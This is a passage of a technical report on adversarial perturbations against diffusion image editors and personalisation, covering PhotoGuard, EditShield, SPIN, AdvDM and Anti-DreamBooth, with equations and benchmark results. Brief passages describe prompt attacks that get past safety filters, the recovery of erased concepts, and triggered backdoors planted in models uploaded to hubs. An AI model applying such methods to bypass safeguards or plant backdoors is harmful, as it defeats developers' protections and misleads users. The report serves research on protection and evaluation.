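# Adversarial attacks on text-to-image diffusion models through their internal representations

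## How image generators represent pictures and prompts, and what an attack on them optimises

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Many of these models can also edit a photograph according to an instruction. While generating an image, the model computes internal representations, which are arrays of numbers that stand for the prompt, the photograph and the unfinished image. An adversarial attack changes the model's input, or the model itself, in a way optimised to alter these representations and therefore the output.

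People mount such attacks for different reasons. A photographer may add faint noise to a portrait so that image editors fail on it. A tester may look for a prompt that brings back content the developer tried to delete from the model. Papers on image protection often call the photographer's noise a "defence", which gets confusing when someone tries to remove the noise. This report calls the noise an attack, and uses "defence" for anything that restores or preserves the generation the attack was meant to spoil.

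### One picture, from prompt to pixels

Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Its three parts are an image autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoiser.

The autoencoder consists of two networks. The image encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. The main reason for compressing pictures is to save computation. Most of the bits in a digital photograph encode detail that people barely see, and the most computationally demanding part of the system doesn't need to process them.

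Suppose a user types "a lighthouse in fog". The text encoder (CLIP, in Stable Diffusion) converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors called the text embedding. The program also fills a latent with random noise. The denoiser takes this noisy latent, the current step number and the text embedding, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program subtracts some of the predicted noise and runs the denoiser again on the result. Diffusion models repeat this between 25 and 1,000 times, according to Rombach and colleagues. The decoder then runs once to convert the final latent into a picture of the lighthouse.

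At each step, Stable Diffusion makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and amplifies the difference between them by a factor larger than one. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, also amplifies any change an attack makes to the prediction with the prompt.

Training teaches the denoiser to recognise noise by adding known noise to real pictures. Write $z_0$ for the latent of a training picture, $c$ for the embedding of its caption and $n$ for random noise. (Papers usually write the noise as ε, but they use the same letter for the size limit on an attack, so the noise is $n$ here.) The training program picks a step $t$ at random and mixes the two:

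$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so late steps are almost all noise. The loss is the squared gap between the true noise and the denoiser's prediction $n_\theta$, averaged over pictures, steps and draws of noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\, n - n_\theta(z_t, t, c) \,\big\|^2$$

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use flow matching, which mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,n$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $n - z_0$, instead of the noise (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*).

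To edit a photograph, the program must supply it to the diffusion model. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, describe the older method, in which the program encodes the photograph, adds noise to its latent and starts denoising from there, so that the result keeps much of the original layout. To edit only one region, the program also freezes the rest. Newer editors feed the photograph's latent to the denoiser as a separate input at every step. Both methods encode the photograph first, so a change to its pixels affects the output only by changing the latent.

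### How prompt and photograph reach the denoiser

Until recently the denoiser was nearly always a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent grid through a series of mostly convolutional layers, processes it at its smallest size in a middle block, and expands it again. The features in the middle block are called h-space, and high-level content is concentrated there.

The prompt enters a U-Net through cross-attention layers. From each position in the picture the layer computes a query vector, and from each token of the prompt (roughly, each word or piece of a word) it computes a key vector and a value vector. It then evaluates

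$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. In words: the layer compares a picture position's query with every key, the softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. A position where the lighthouse is forming might put most of its weight on "lighthouse" and little on "fog".

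Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, using small patches of the latent as tokens. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) counts diffusion transformers among the dominant families of generator. The Stable Diffusion 3 version keeps separate weights for text and image tokens but joins the two sequences for attention, so any token can draw on any other. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the shared keys and values as $K = [K_t; K_v]$ and $V = [V_t; V_v]$, where the semicolon joins the text and image matrices end to end. In a cross-attention U-Net, the image features attend to a fixed text embedding, whereas in the joint design the text tokens also have queries, so they change from layer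 to layer in response to the picture.

Image editors built this way add a third group of tokens. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) encodes the photograph, or source image, into latent source tokens and appends them to the canvas tokens, which represent the image being generated. Both groups cover the same grid of rows and columns, so the model adds a constant offset to the source tokens' position codes to distinguish the groups. For a 512 × 512 picture, each of these two groups has 1,024 tokens, one for every 16 × 16 block of pixels. With 512 text tokens, the full sequence has 2,560 tokens.

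The softmax weights add up to one, so each canvas token divides a fixed amount of attention among text, canvas and source. A group's share is its attention mass, and an attack that changes one group's share always changes what the others receive. In a made-up example, the shares are 0.2 for the text, 0.5 for the canvas and 0.3 for the source. If an attack forces the source share to zero and the others keep their proportions, the text share rises to about 0.29 and the canvas share to about 0.71. If it forces the source share to one, no attention remains for the text instruction.

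### The common template

An attacker can target any stage of this process. The image encoder's latent and the text encoder's embedding come first, followed by the denoiser's internal features (such as h-space) and attention weights, then the denoiser's prediction, and last the finished picture.

The stage an attack targets considerably affects how much time and memory it needs, because the attacker has to compute gradients from that stage back to the input. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, timed several attacks on FLUX.1 Kontext. An attack that stops at the image encoder took 0.039 seconds per step and about half a minute per picture, while one that goes through the denoiser to its prediction took 1.245 seconds per step and more than sixteen minutes per picture. Targeting the finished picture is even more demanding, since the gradient has to pass through every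 denoising step. Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics processor when they tried this, so they used only a few steps.

Most of these attacks fit one template. Let $x$ be the input and $\delta$ the change to it. The attacker chooses an internal function $r$, which returns the state at the chosen stage; a reference representation $r^*$, which is the state to approach or avoid; a distance $D$; and a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. An attack that pushes towards the reference solves

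$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; D\big(r(x+\delta),\, r^*\big)$$

and one that pushes away from it maximises the same quantity. The notation $\|\delta\|_\infty$ means the largest single entry of $\delta$, so the constraint applies to each pixel value separately.

The reference can come from several places.

- It can be a fixed target. PhotoGuard, the method of Salman and colleagues, pushes a photograph's latent towards a chosen target such as the latent of a plain grey image.
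- It can be the clean input's own state, which the attacker records before changing anything and then moves away from. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, describe an earlier method called EditShield that does this with the image encoder. The same idea works on prompts, with the text embedding of the original wording as the state to leave behind.
- It can be an average over samples. The attacker runs many inputs that share some property and averages their internal states, so that the accidents of any one input largely cancel.
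- It can be a difference of averages: the mean state over inputs that have a property minus the mean over inputs that lack it. The result is a direction and not a point. Steering vectors, which someone adds straight to a model's hidden states, often come from this calculation.
- There may be none. The attacker then simply raises the model's own training loss. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, ran this attack on FLUX.1 Kontext under the name Diff-PGD and got mild blur and lighting artefacts, with the face still clearly recognisable.

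"None" means that the attacker has not chosen a target internal state. These attacks still involve a picture, because a training loss always compares a prediction with some true answer. Attacks on attention also fit the scheme loosely. Shen and colleagues push the source's attention mass towards zero, and Abdel Magid and colleagues push it towards one. Both numbers count as fixed targets, though they can be set without running the model. Grebe and colleagues maximise the entropy of the attention weights, roughly how evenly they spread, which uses neither a reference state nor the training loss.

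The template also omits what happens to the altered picture before someone uses it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protections that owners apply to their own images, includes this step by stating the goal as $F(g(\tilde x)) \neq y$. Here $\tilde x$ is the altered picture, $g$ is whatever happens to it before use, such as compression, resizing or a deliberate attempt to clean it, $F$ is the unwanted use, and $y$ is the result that use is meant to produce. Minimising a distance on the picture before $g$ is applied does not guarantee that the protection will survive $g$. The survey finds that researchers have mostly tested protections against people who do little or nothing to get round them.

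### Projected gradient descent, with one pixel

The usual way to solve the optimisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The standard citation for it is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper about training networks that withstand such perturbations. Each update computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value, moves every value by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign, and then clips anything that has gone too far:

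$$x' \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,255]}\Big(x + \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}) - x\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the current altered picture, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise. To lower $\mathcal{L}$ instead, the attacker flips the sign of the step.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, which is the limit. A fifth step would give 130, and the clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient turns negative after the second step, the value goes from 124 back to 122. The outer clip matters only near the ends of the scale. For example, a pixel that starts at 3 can rise to 11 but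 cannot fall below 0.

Using only the sign discards the gradient's size, so a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. This works because the limit on changes applies to each value separately, so for a small step it is best to move every value by the full amount. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Changing one of them by eight levels has almost no effect, but the attack changes all of them in directions whose effects add up inside the network. Random noise lacks this coordination. When Salman and colleagues added random noise of the same strength as their attack, the edits came out almost the same as those made from the untouched photographs.

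Real attacks take many more than four steps, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Grebe and colleagues use 100 updates with a step of 2/255, at budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. Shen and colleagues use 800 updates with a step of 0.005 and a budget of 0.1. That budget is 25.5 levels out of 255 if the program stores pixel values from 0 to 1, and 12.75 levels if it stores them from −1 to 1. The scale is probably −1 to 1, since Abdel Magid and colleagues apply the same 0.005 step on that scale when they rerun the method. Budgets from different papers are comparable only when expressed on the same scale.

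An image owner also does not know which instruction someone will later type. Shen and colleagues randomly draw one of 60 sample instructions, a denoising step and fresh noise for each update, so that the perturbation does not depend on one combination. Grebe and colleagues leave the instruction empty.

### Who controls what

The image owner can change only the pixels, and only before the picture goes online. In the setting of Grebe and colleagues, the owner has the weights of an openly published editor and can compute gradients through it, but does not know what instruction someone else will later give or which variant of the editor they will use. That person runs the editor on their own machine, where no provider can moderate its use.

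The user controls the prompt. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides prompt attacks by aim. Some make the picture stop matching a harmless prompt, which exposes the model's fragility, and others get past safeguards to produce forbidden content. A pixel budget doesn't apply to text, so the limit is on characters or words; one attack in the survey appends five characters. A tester who has the model's weights can also optimise the text embedding directly, which can reach vectors that no written prompt produces. If this succeeds, the model can still generate the content, but an ordinary user may not be able to make it do so.

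The supplier controls the weights and the code that runs them. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, point out that people download pretrained models from open platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a manipulated one. A supplier can train a model to produce a chosen picture whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input, or can alter hidden states while the model runs. No pixel budget applies either. In practice, though, the model has to behave normally the rest of the time, or people will stop using it.

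Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's full weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works without access to its internals. White-box attacks are informative in security research because they show the worst an adversary could do. The survey of owner-side protection points out that the white-box case is the easy one for image owners. They can rarely inspect the service that will process their pictures, so a claim of protection has to hold on models they have never seen.

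### How the studies keep score

Edit success rate is the share of edits that a judge accepts as having carried out the instruction, so a low rate means strong protection. The judge is usually a model that takes both images and text. Abdel Magid and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-30B, while Grebe and colleagues use Gemini 3.5 Flash and check its judgments against human ratings. In both studies, a successful edit must also preserve the person's identity and avoid serious visible flaws. The rate therefore does not distinguish between an edit that follows the instruction but shows a different person and one that returns the original photograph, because both count as failures.

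These rates are hard to interpret on their own because editors also fail on unprotected images and judges disagree. In Grebe and colleagues' study, the model judge rated the editor FIBO-Edit successful on only 57% of unprotected images from the AnyEdit benchmark, so a rate of 50% on protected images there would mean very little. With PhotoGuard protection and the same editor on another benchmark, EditBench, the model judge accepted 50% of edits and the human raters accepted 73%. The human raters accepted 80% without protection, so by their ratings PhotoGuard would be nearly worthless.

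LPIPS measures how different two images look by passing both through a trained vision network and comparing the features. A value of 0 means no difference. These studies use it to compare the original photograph with the protected one, where a low value means the protection has barely changed how the photograph looks. They need this measure because the pixel budget is a poor guide to what people notice. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests on face portraits with FLUX.1 Kontext, PhotoGuard's perturbation had an LPIPS of 0.13 and DeContext's had 0.34 at the same budget of 12/255. Grebe and colleagues therefore consider comparisons at a single budget unfair, and plot edit success against LPIPS over five budgets.

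Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Tests of concept erasure (changing a model so that it no longer generates some object, style or person) typically report it as the share of prompts for which the supposedly erased content reappears, usually judged by an image classifier. The rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. A tester who generates ten pictures per prompt and counts the attempt as a success if any of them shows the erased content will report a higher rate than a tester who generates one, even if the model is the same.

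## PhotoGuard: pushing an image's latent towards a chosen target

PhotoGuard, which Salman and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, consists of two attacks. The encoder attack changes a photograph so that its latent resembles that of a chosen target image, while the diffusion attack changes it so that the finished edit resembles a target image. Researchers still run the encoder attack as a baseline because it needs little compute. The diffusion attack disrupts edits more thoroughly, at least for the prompt used to generate it, but needs far more compute.

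### The encoder attack

The owner chooses a target picture, for instance a plain grey one, and encodes it once to get a target latent. Projected gradient descent then searches for a perturbation that brings the photograph's latent close to that target:

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \big\|_2^2$$

Here $E$ is the image encoder. Salman and colleagues used 200 updates with a step of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. (Their printed pseudocode subtracts the accumulated perturbation from an already perturbed picture at each update, which would let the total change grow past the budget. The formula is presumably what they meant.)

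Neither the prompt nor the denoiser appears in the formula, so the attack takes little compute and the image's owner doesn't have to guess future prompts. This also limits the attack, because the editing model would still receive the prompt even if the latent matched the grey target exactly.

The paper shows the limitation with a photograph of two men watching tennis and the prompt "two men in a wedding". The program keeps the men's heads fixed and regenerates everything else, a form of editing called inpainting. After the encoder attack, the output still shows two men in wedding suits, though with flaws that reveal the manipulation.

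### The diffusion attack

To suppress the prompt as well, the diffusion attack sets its target at the other end of the process:

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}} \big\|_2^2$$

The function $f$ is the whole editor, including encoding, denoising and decoding, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is an image such as a plain grey square or random noise. In the tennis example, this attack completely removes the wedding suits from the output.

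The diffusion attack takes more computation because its gradients must pass back through the denoising steps. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, timed both attacks on an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3 with an RTX 5090 graphics card. The encoder attack took 8.4 seconds per picture and the diffusion attack took 311 seconds. Grebe and colleagues considered the diffusion attack impractical on the large transformer editors they studied and tested only the encoder attack.

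The diffusion attack also needs an instruction, because $f$ cannot run without one, and its advantage over the encoder attack seems to depend on that instruction. Gu and colleagues compared edits of protected and unprotected photographs using LPIPS, where a higher value means that the attack changed the edit more. With the instruction used to compute the diffusion attack's perturbation, the diffusion attack scored 0.39 on Stable Diffusion 3 and the encoder attack scored 0.33. With five other instructions, both scored 0.30. The encoder attack does not use an instruction, so its small drop probably reflects the new instructions themselves.

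### What the original evaluation measured

Salman and colleagues generated 60 edits and compared each edit of a protected photograph with the edit of the unprotected original, using the same prompt and random seed. One measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The average SSIM was 0.75 for photographs with random noise added, 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the diffusion attack. The order was the same on the other similarity measures. The diffusion attack also made the edits match their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP.

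The random-noise figure is the right baseline because even a harmless change to the input alters the details of an edit. It also partly corrects for how the researchers picked their seeds. For each photograph, they searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version, then reused it on the protected one. The unprotected edits were therefore chosen to look good, and almost any disturbance could make them look worse.

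More seriously, these scores measure how much the edited images differ, not whether the edit of the protected photograph failed. If that edit produced a different but equally convincing wedding picture, SSIM would be low and the owner would have gained nothing. The 2026 studies use edit success rates for this reason, and their results are much less uniform.

### EditShield: moving away from the clean latent

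EditShield (2024) also attacks the image encoder, but instead of a target picture it uses the untouched photograph's own latent, as the state to leave behind. Leaving out a penalty on the perturbation, the objective has the form

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)$$

Grebe and colleagues, who re-implemented EditShield, report that it randomly blurs, slightly rotates or crops the picture during optimisation, which should make the perturbation less fragile. They also found that the pseudocode in the paper's supplement normalises the gradient, while the main text doesn't mention this. In their adaptation, normalising made the updates much smaller, so they left it out. Two careful re-implementations of EditShield could therefore differ considerably in strength.

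PhotoGuard needs a target, and the perturbation budget may be too small to bring the latent near it, whereas EditShield needs only the clean photograph and can move the latent in any direction. But for EditShield, the distance from the clean latent is at its minimum when $\delta$ is zero, so its gradient there is zero and projected gradient descent would never leave the starting point without some randomness. A random initial perturbation is enough, and so is sampling from the encoder, since a variational autoencoder then gives slightly different latents for the same picture.

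Accepting every direction is also risky, because the optimiser may find one that changes the latent a lot but barely changes the picture.

### A large latent shift with little to see

In *RAPID*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to let an image-generation service make its outputs poor training data for a competitor without visibly degrading them for customers. Optimising each picture separately was too slow. PhotoGuard with 200 updates took 119 seconds and about 33.6 GB of memory for a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture. They instead retrained the service's decoder so that every picture it produced would already contain a perturbation.

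They then compared several objectives for training this decoder, all under the same limit on visible change. For each objective, they passed the perturbed pictures through the encoder of a stand-in for the competitor's model and measured how far the latents had moved from those of the clean pictures. They also decoded the latents and measured how different the reconstructions looked.

PhotoGuard's grey-target objective produced a latent gap of 38, compared with 63 for Nightshade, which also aims at an external target, and 115 for maximising the distance from the clean latent, as EditShield does. These are mean squared errors, so only their relative sizes matter. The reconstructions didn't change in proportion to the latent gap. From Nightshade to direct maximisation, the colour difference fell from 3.5 to 2.8 on a standard perceptual scale, and LPIPS stayed at about 0.13 to 0.14.

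Wang and colleagues call this a latent shortcut. They suggest that an autoencoder's decoder tends to pull a disturbed latent back towards an ordinary picture, which removes much of the disturbance. Their comparison doesn't test that explanation directly. The pattern is also less consistent than the name implies. Direct maximisation did more damage than Nightshade as measured by SSIM, and more than the grey target on every measure of visible damage. So latent distance tells us something about visible damage, but it can't replace measuring the damage.

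To fix this, they rewarded colour differences in the reconstruction as well as distance in the latent. The latent distance dropped slightly, to 104, while the colour difference rose to 7.2 and LPIPS to 0.21.

The weak result for the grey target has a separate explanation, which depends on the shared decoder. Suppose a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the decoder's weights moves the latent of picture $i$ by roughly $A_i\Delta\theta$, where $A_i$ is a fixed matrix, and let $d_i$ be the offset from that picture's clean latent to its target. Over $N$ pictures, the two losses to minimise are

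$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|A_i\Delta\theta - d_i\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{self}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|A_i\Delta\theta\|^2$$

A single $\Delta\theta$ can make $L_{\text{target}}$ small only if it moves every picture by that picture's particular offset, and usually no such $\Delta\theta$ exists. $L_{\text{self}}$ only requires the movements to be large. When an owner protects photographs one at a time, this constraint disappears because each photograph gets its own perturbation. The ranking of objectives in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether PhotoGuard or EditShield works better on single photographs. The warning about distance probably still applies, since it concerns how a decoder handles a shifted latent, but the experiment involved no image editing.

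### SPIN: predicting the edit from an early step

An editor does much more to a latent than decode it. Gu and colleagues argue that later denoising can weaken a disturbance in any intermediate representation, and that an attack should therefore be judged by its effect on the edit. SPIN estimates that effect without running the whole process:

1. Before the optimisation starts, the program makes one complete edit of the clean photograph with a sample instruction. It keeps the final latent, $z_{\text{ref}}$, as the state to move away from.
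2. At each update, it encodes the protected photograph and runs only the beginning of the denoising process.
3. It adds different random noise to the resulting state to create four slightly different continuations.
4. For each continuation, it predicts the finished latent in a single jump.
5. It changes the pixels to increase the average cosine distance between the four predictions and $z_{\text{ref}}$.

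The jump in step 4 follows from the definition of flow matching: subtracting $t$ times the velocity $n - z_0$ from the noisy latent $z_t$ leaves exactly $z_0$. The program only has the denoiser's estimate $\hat v$ of the velocity, which gives

$$\tilde z_0 = z_t - t\,\hat v$$

Early in denoising, many finished pictures are still possible, and an ideal denoiser would return their average. The prediction is therefore rough, but it is a prediction of the output, and the gradient has to pass through only a few calls to the denoiser. In the same timing test, SPIN took 16 seconds per picture and PhotoGuard's diffusion attack took 311 seconds.

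The main experiment used 500 pictures, a budget of 8/255 and 20 updates. Two vision-language models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, judged whether each edit of a protected picture had failed, either by not following the instruction or by being too damaged to use. An edit counted as a failure only if both models judged it to be one. The table gives the percentage of edits that failed, so higher numbers mean stronger protection. "Same" refers to the instruction used to compute the perturbation, where the attack needed one, and "new" refers to five other instructions.

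| Attack | Stable Diffusion 3, same | Stable Diffusion 3, new | InstructPix2Pix, same | InstructPix2Pix, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 58 | 67 | 83 | 82 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 66 | 64 | 83 | 81 |
| EditShield | 60 | 50 | 77 | 79 |
| SPIN | 90 | 85 | 94 | 91 |

SPIN performs best in every comparison, but the absolute numbers are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often edits fail on unprotected images. InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, may fail often even without an attack.

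The LPIPS results include random noise of the same strength as a baseline. On InstructPix2Pix, noise changed the edits by 0.20, EditShield by 0.42, PhotoGuard's encoder attack by 0.56 and SPIN by 0.70. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 0.28, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.67, so by this measure EditShield and PhotoGuard barely beat random noise there. PhotoGuard may have been at a disadvantage, because its budget was half that used in the original work. If the baselines also ran for 20 updates, as the timing comparison suggests, it also had only a tenth of the original number of updates.

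Most of SPIN's advantage comes from the one-step prediction. On Stable Diffusion 3, a single random continuation already gave an LPIPS of 0.65, and for new instructions, one continuation and four gave nearly the same LPIPS (0.5702 and 0.5704). On InstructPix2Pix, the extra continuations helped somewhat more with new instructions, raising LPIPS from 0.51 to 0.55.

### The encoder attacks on 2026 editors

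Salman and colleagues warned that their perturbations might not work on future models. They proposed that developers train each new model to respond to the old perturbations, in effect adding a backdoor for image owners. In the recent tests of PhotoGuard and EditShield on transformer editors, the researchers recomputed every perturbation using the new editor's own encoder, which is an easier task than getting old perturbations to work on a new model.

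PhotoGuard had almost no effect in tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own attack on attention. On FLUX.1 Kontext with BodyBench, a set of synthetic full-body photographs, the edit success rate was 81.6% without protection and 81.8% with PhotoGuard at 12/255. On face portraits from another benchmark, InpaintGuardBench, it fell from 82.0% to 78.0%. On FIBO-Edit, it fell from 81.8% to 81.3% for the full-body photographs and rose from 80.0% to 82.3% for the portraits.

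The perturbation did make the people in the edits look less like themselves. ArcFace, a face-recognition model, measured how closely the face in each edit matched the original. On BodyBench, the average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.57 with FLUX.1 Kontext and from 0.84 to 0.46 with FIBO-Edit. But the model judge, which was supposed to reject edits that lost the person's identity, accepted about as many edits as it did without the perturbation.

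Grebe and colleagues got very different results on FLUX.2. The table shows their edit success rates in percent, with the model judge's figure first and the human raters' second. "Closed-frame" edits change something within the existing scene, and "open-frame" edits put the subject into a new one. Both kinds of edit come from VetoBench, the benchmark built for that study.

| Editor and test | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | EditShield |
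| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2, AnyEdit | 78.7 / 67.3 | 10.0 / 9.3 | 10.7 / 14.0 |
| FLUX.2, EditBench | 70.0 / 66.0 | 20.0 / 18.3 | 14.0 / 20.3 |
| FLUX.2, closed-frame | 78.7 / 89.3 | 18.0 / 11.3 | 6.0 / 13.3 |
| FLUX.2, open-frame | 83.3 / 88.7 | 6.0 / 7.3 | 5.3 / 6.0 |
| FIBO-Edit, AnyEdit | 57.0 / 65.0 | 33.3 / 41.3 | 18.7 / 22.7 |
| FIBO-Edit, EditBench | 70.7 / 79.7 | 50.0 / 73.3 | 33.7 / 46.7 |
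| FIBO-Edit, closed-frame | 67.3 / 86.0 | 35.3 / 59.3 | 10.7 / 38.0 |
| FIBO-Edit, open-frame | 48.7 / 58.7 | 28.0 / 41.3 | 24.7 / 29.3 |

These figures come from different perturbation budgets, because the researchers chose the best compromise between protection and visible damage for each attack, editor and benchmark. On FLUX.2, PhotoGuard used 16/255 for AnyEdit and 12/255 elsewhere, and EditShield used 8/255 throughout. On FIBO-Edit, both used 32/255, the largest budget tested.

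At 12/255, then, PhotoGuard cut open-frame success on FLUX.2 from 83.3% to 6.0%, and the same method at the same budget left success on FLUX.1 Kontext unchanged. The budgets really are the same size. In both cases the protected photographs differ from the originals by about 29 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-by-pixel measure. Several other things differ:

- **Editor.** One study attacked the encoder of FLUX.1 Kontext and the other that of a compressed, 32-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2.
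- **Optimisation.** The Kontext runs used 800 updates, with a step that began at about 0.6 pixel levels and shrank to a hundredth of that. The FLUX.2 runs used 100 updates of 2 levels each.
- **Pictures and instructions.** BodyBench supplied 30 full-body photographs with 15 instructions each, many of them about changing clothes or setting. The open-frame test had 150 synthetic pictures with one instruction each.
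- **Judge.** Qwen3-VL-30B judged the Kontext edits and Gemini 3.5 Flash the FLUX.2 edits.
- **Visibility.** The protected photographs had an LPIPS of 0.12 for Kontext and 0.22 for FLUX.2, so the FLUX.2 perturbations were more noticeable by that measure.

The judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Human raters accepted only 7.3% of the protected open-frame edits on FLUX.2. On FLUX.1 Kontext, PickScore, a separate model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, gave nearly the same score with protection as without (22.3 and 22.4). Too little optimisation also seems unlikely to explain it, since the failed attack had eight times as many updates, and its steps were large enough in total to cross the permitted range many times. The gap could still come from the editing models, the pictures or finer details of the two implementations. The results cannot separate these explanations, because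 neither study ran PhotoGuard on both FLUX models.

FIBO-Edit appears in both studies, and PhotoGuard was weak in both. With a perturbation limit of 12/255, PhotoGuard had no clear effect on edit success. With a limit of 32/255, human raters still accepted between 41% and 73% of edits.

EditShield did better than PhotoGuard on FIBO-Edit in all four tests, but it damaged the photograph more visibly (LPIPS of 0.51 to 0.61, against 0.37 to 0.43). On FLUX.2 the two had similar success rates, and EditShield's perturbations were less visible. Gu and colleagues found EditShield weaker than PhotoGuard on InstructPix2Pix, and on Stable Diffusion 3 with new instructions. The two studies may not have run the same version of EditShield, given the confusion over gradient normalisation, and they used different editors, budgets and judges. On this evidence, neither a grey target nor the photograph's own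 latent is the better reference in general.

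## HAAD: attacking the middle block and cross-attention of a U-Net

PhotoGuard and EditShield are designed to spoil edits of a single photograph. Someone with several photographs of a person can instead train an image generator on them to draw that person in new scenes, which researchers call personalisation or customisation. This is harder for the photographs' owner to prevent, because training on the published photographs changes the network that the attack has to disrupt.

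HAAD is an attack on personalisation that Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*. It is named after h-space, the features in the middle block of a U-Net, but its objective comes from two 2023 attacks that use no reference representation.

### AdvDM: raising the denoising loss

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted to stop people from using textual inversion to copy a painter's style. In textual inversion, the imitator keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for a new word vector that makes the generator reproduce a handful of example pictures. The imitator can then use that vector in a prompt to generate images in the painter's style.

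Their attack, AdvDM, starts from the probability $p_\theta(x)$ that a diffusion model assigns to a picture. The protected picture should look normal to people and be very improbable to the model. This probability is too expensive to compute, but the training loss gives a bound on it:

$$-\log p_\theta(x) \;\le\; L(x)$$

AdvDM therefore raises the loss by signed gradient steps on the pixels, with a random denoising step and fresh noise for each update. (Raising an upper bound doesn't strictly force up the quantity below it, so the derivation is more of a motivation than a proof.)

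In one experiment, Liang and colleagues ran textual inversion on 100 pictures of aeroplanes and generated 1,000 new ones. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals, fell from 0.66 without protection to 0.30 at a budget of 2/255, 0.09 at 4/255 and 0.04 at 8/255. The default of 40 updates took about 6 seconds per picture. A thousand updates worked somewhat better but took 167 seconds.

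Textual inversion is a fairly weak form of imitation because only one word vector can adapt to the pictures. A few months later, Liang and Wu (2023) reported in *Mist* that existing perturbations transferred poorly between methods of imitation and were weak against simple noise purification. They combined several loss terms to address these problems.

### Anti-DreamBooth: a model that changes during the attack

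DreamBooth, a stronger method, retrains the generator itself. The imitator pairs a few photographs with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare token that comes to stand for the subject. A second loss term keeps the model producing ordinary people for "a photo of person", so that the retraining doesn't erase the general category.

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write the owner's problem as two nested optimisations. The imitator trains on the protected photographs, and the owner wants the resulting model to be bad at reconstructing the clean ones:

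$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L_{\text{DreamBooth}}(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i)$$

An exact gradient would have to pass through the whole training run, so they tried two approximations. The simpler one trains a surrogate model once on clean photographs of the person, freezes it, and raises its loss on the photographs to protect. The other, called ASPL, alternates between the model and the pictures:

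1. Copy the current surrogate and train the copy briefly on clean photographs.
2. Use the copy to update the perturbations so that its loss rises.
3. Train the original surrogate on the newly perturbed photographs, as an imitator would.
4. Repeat.

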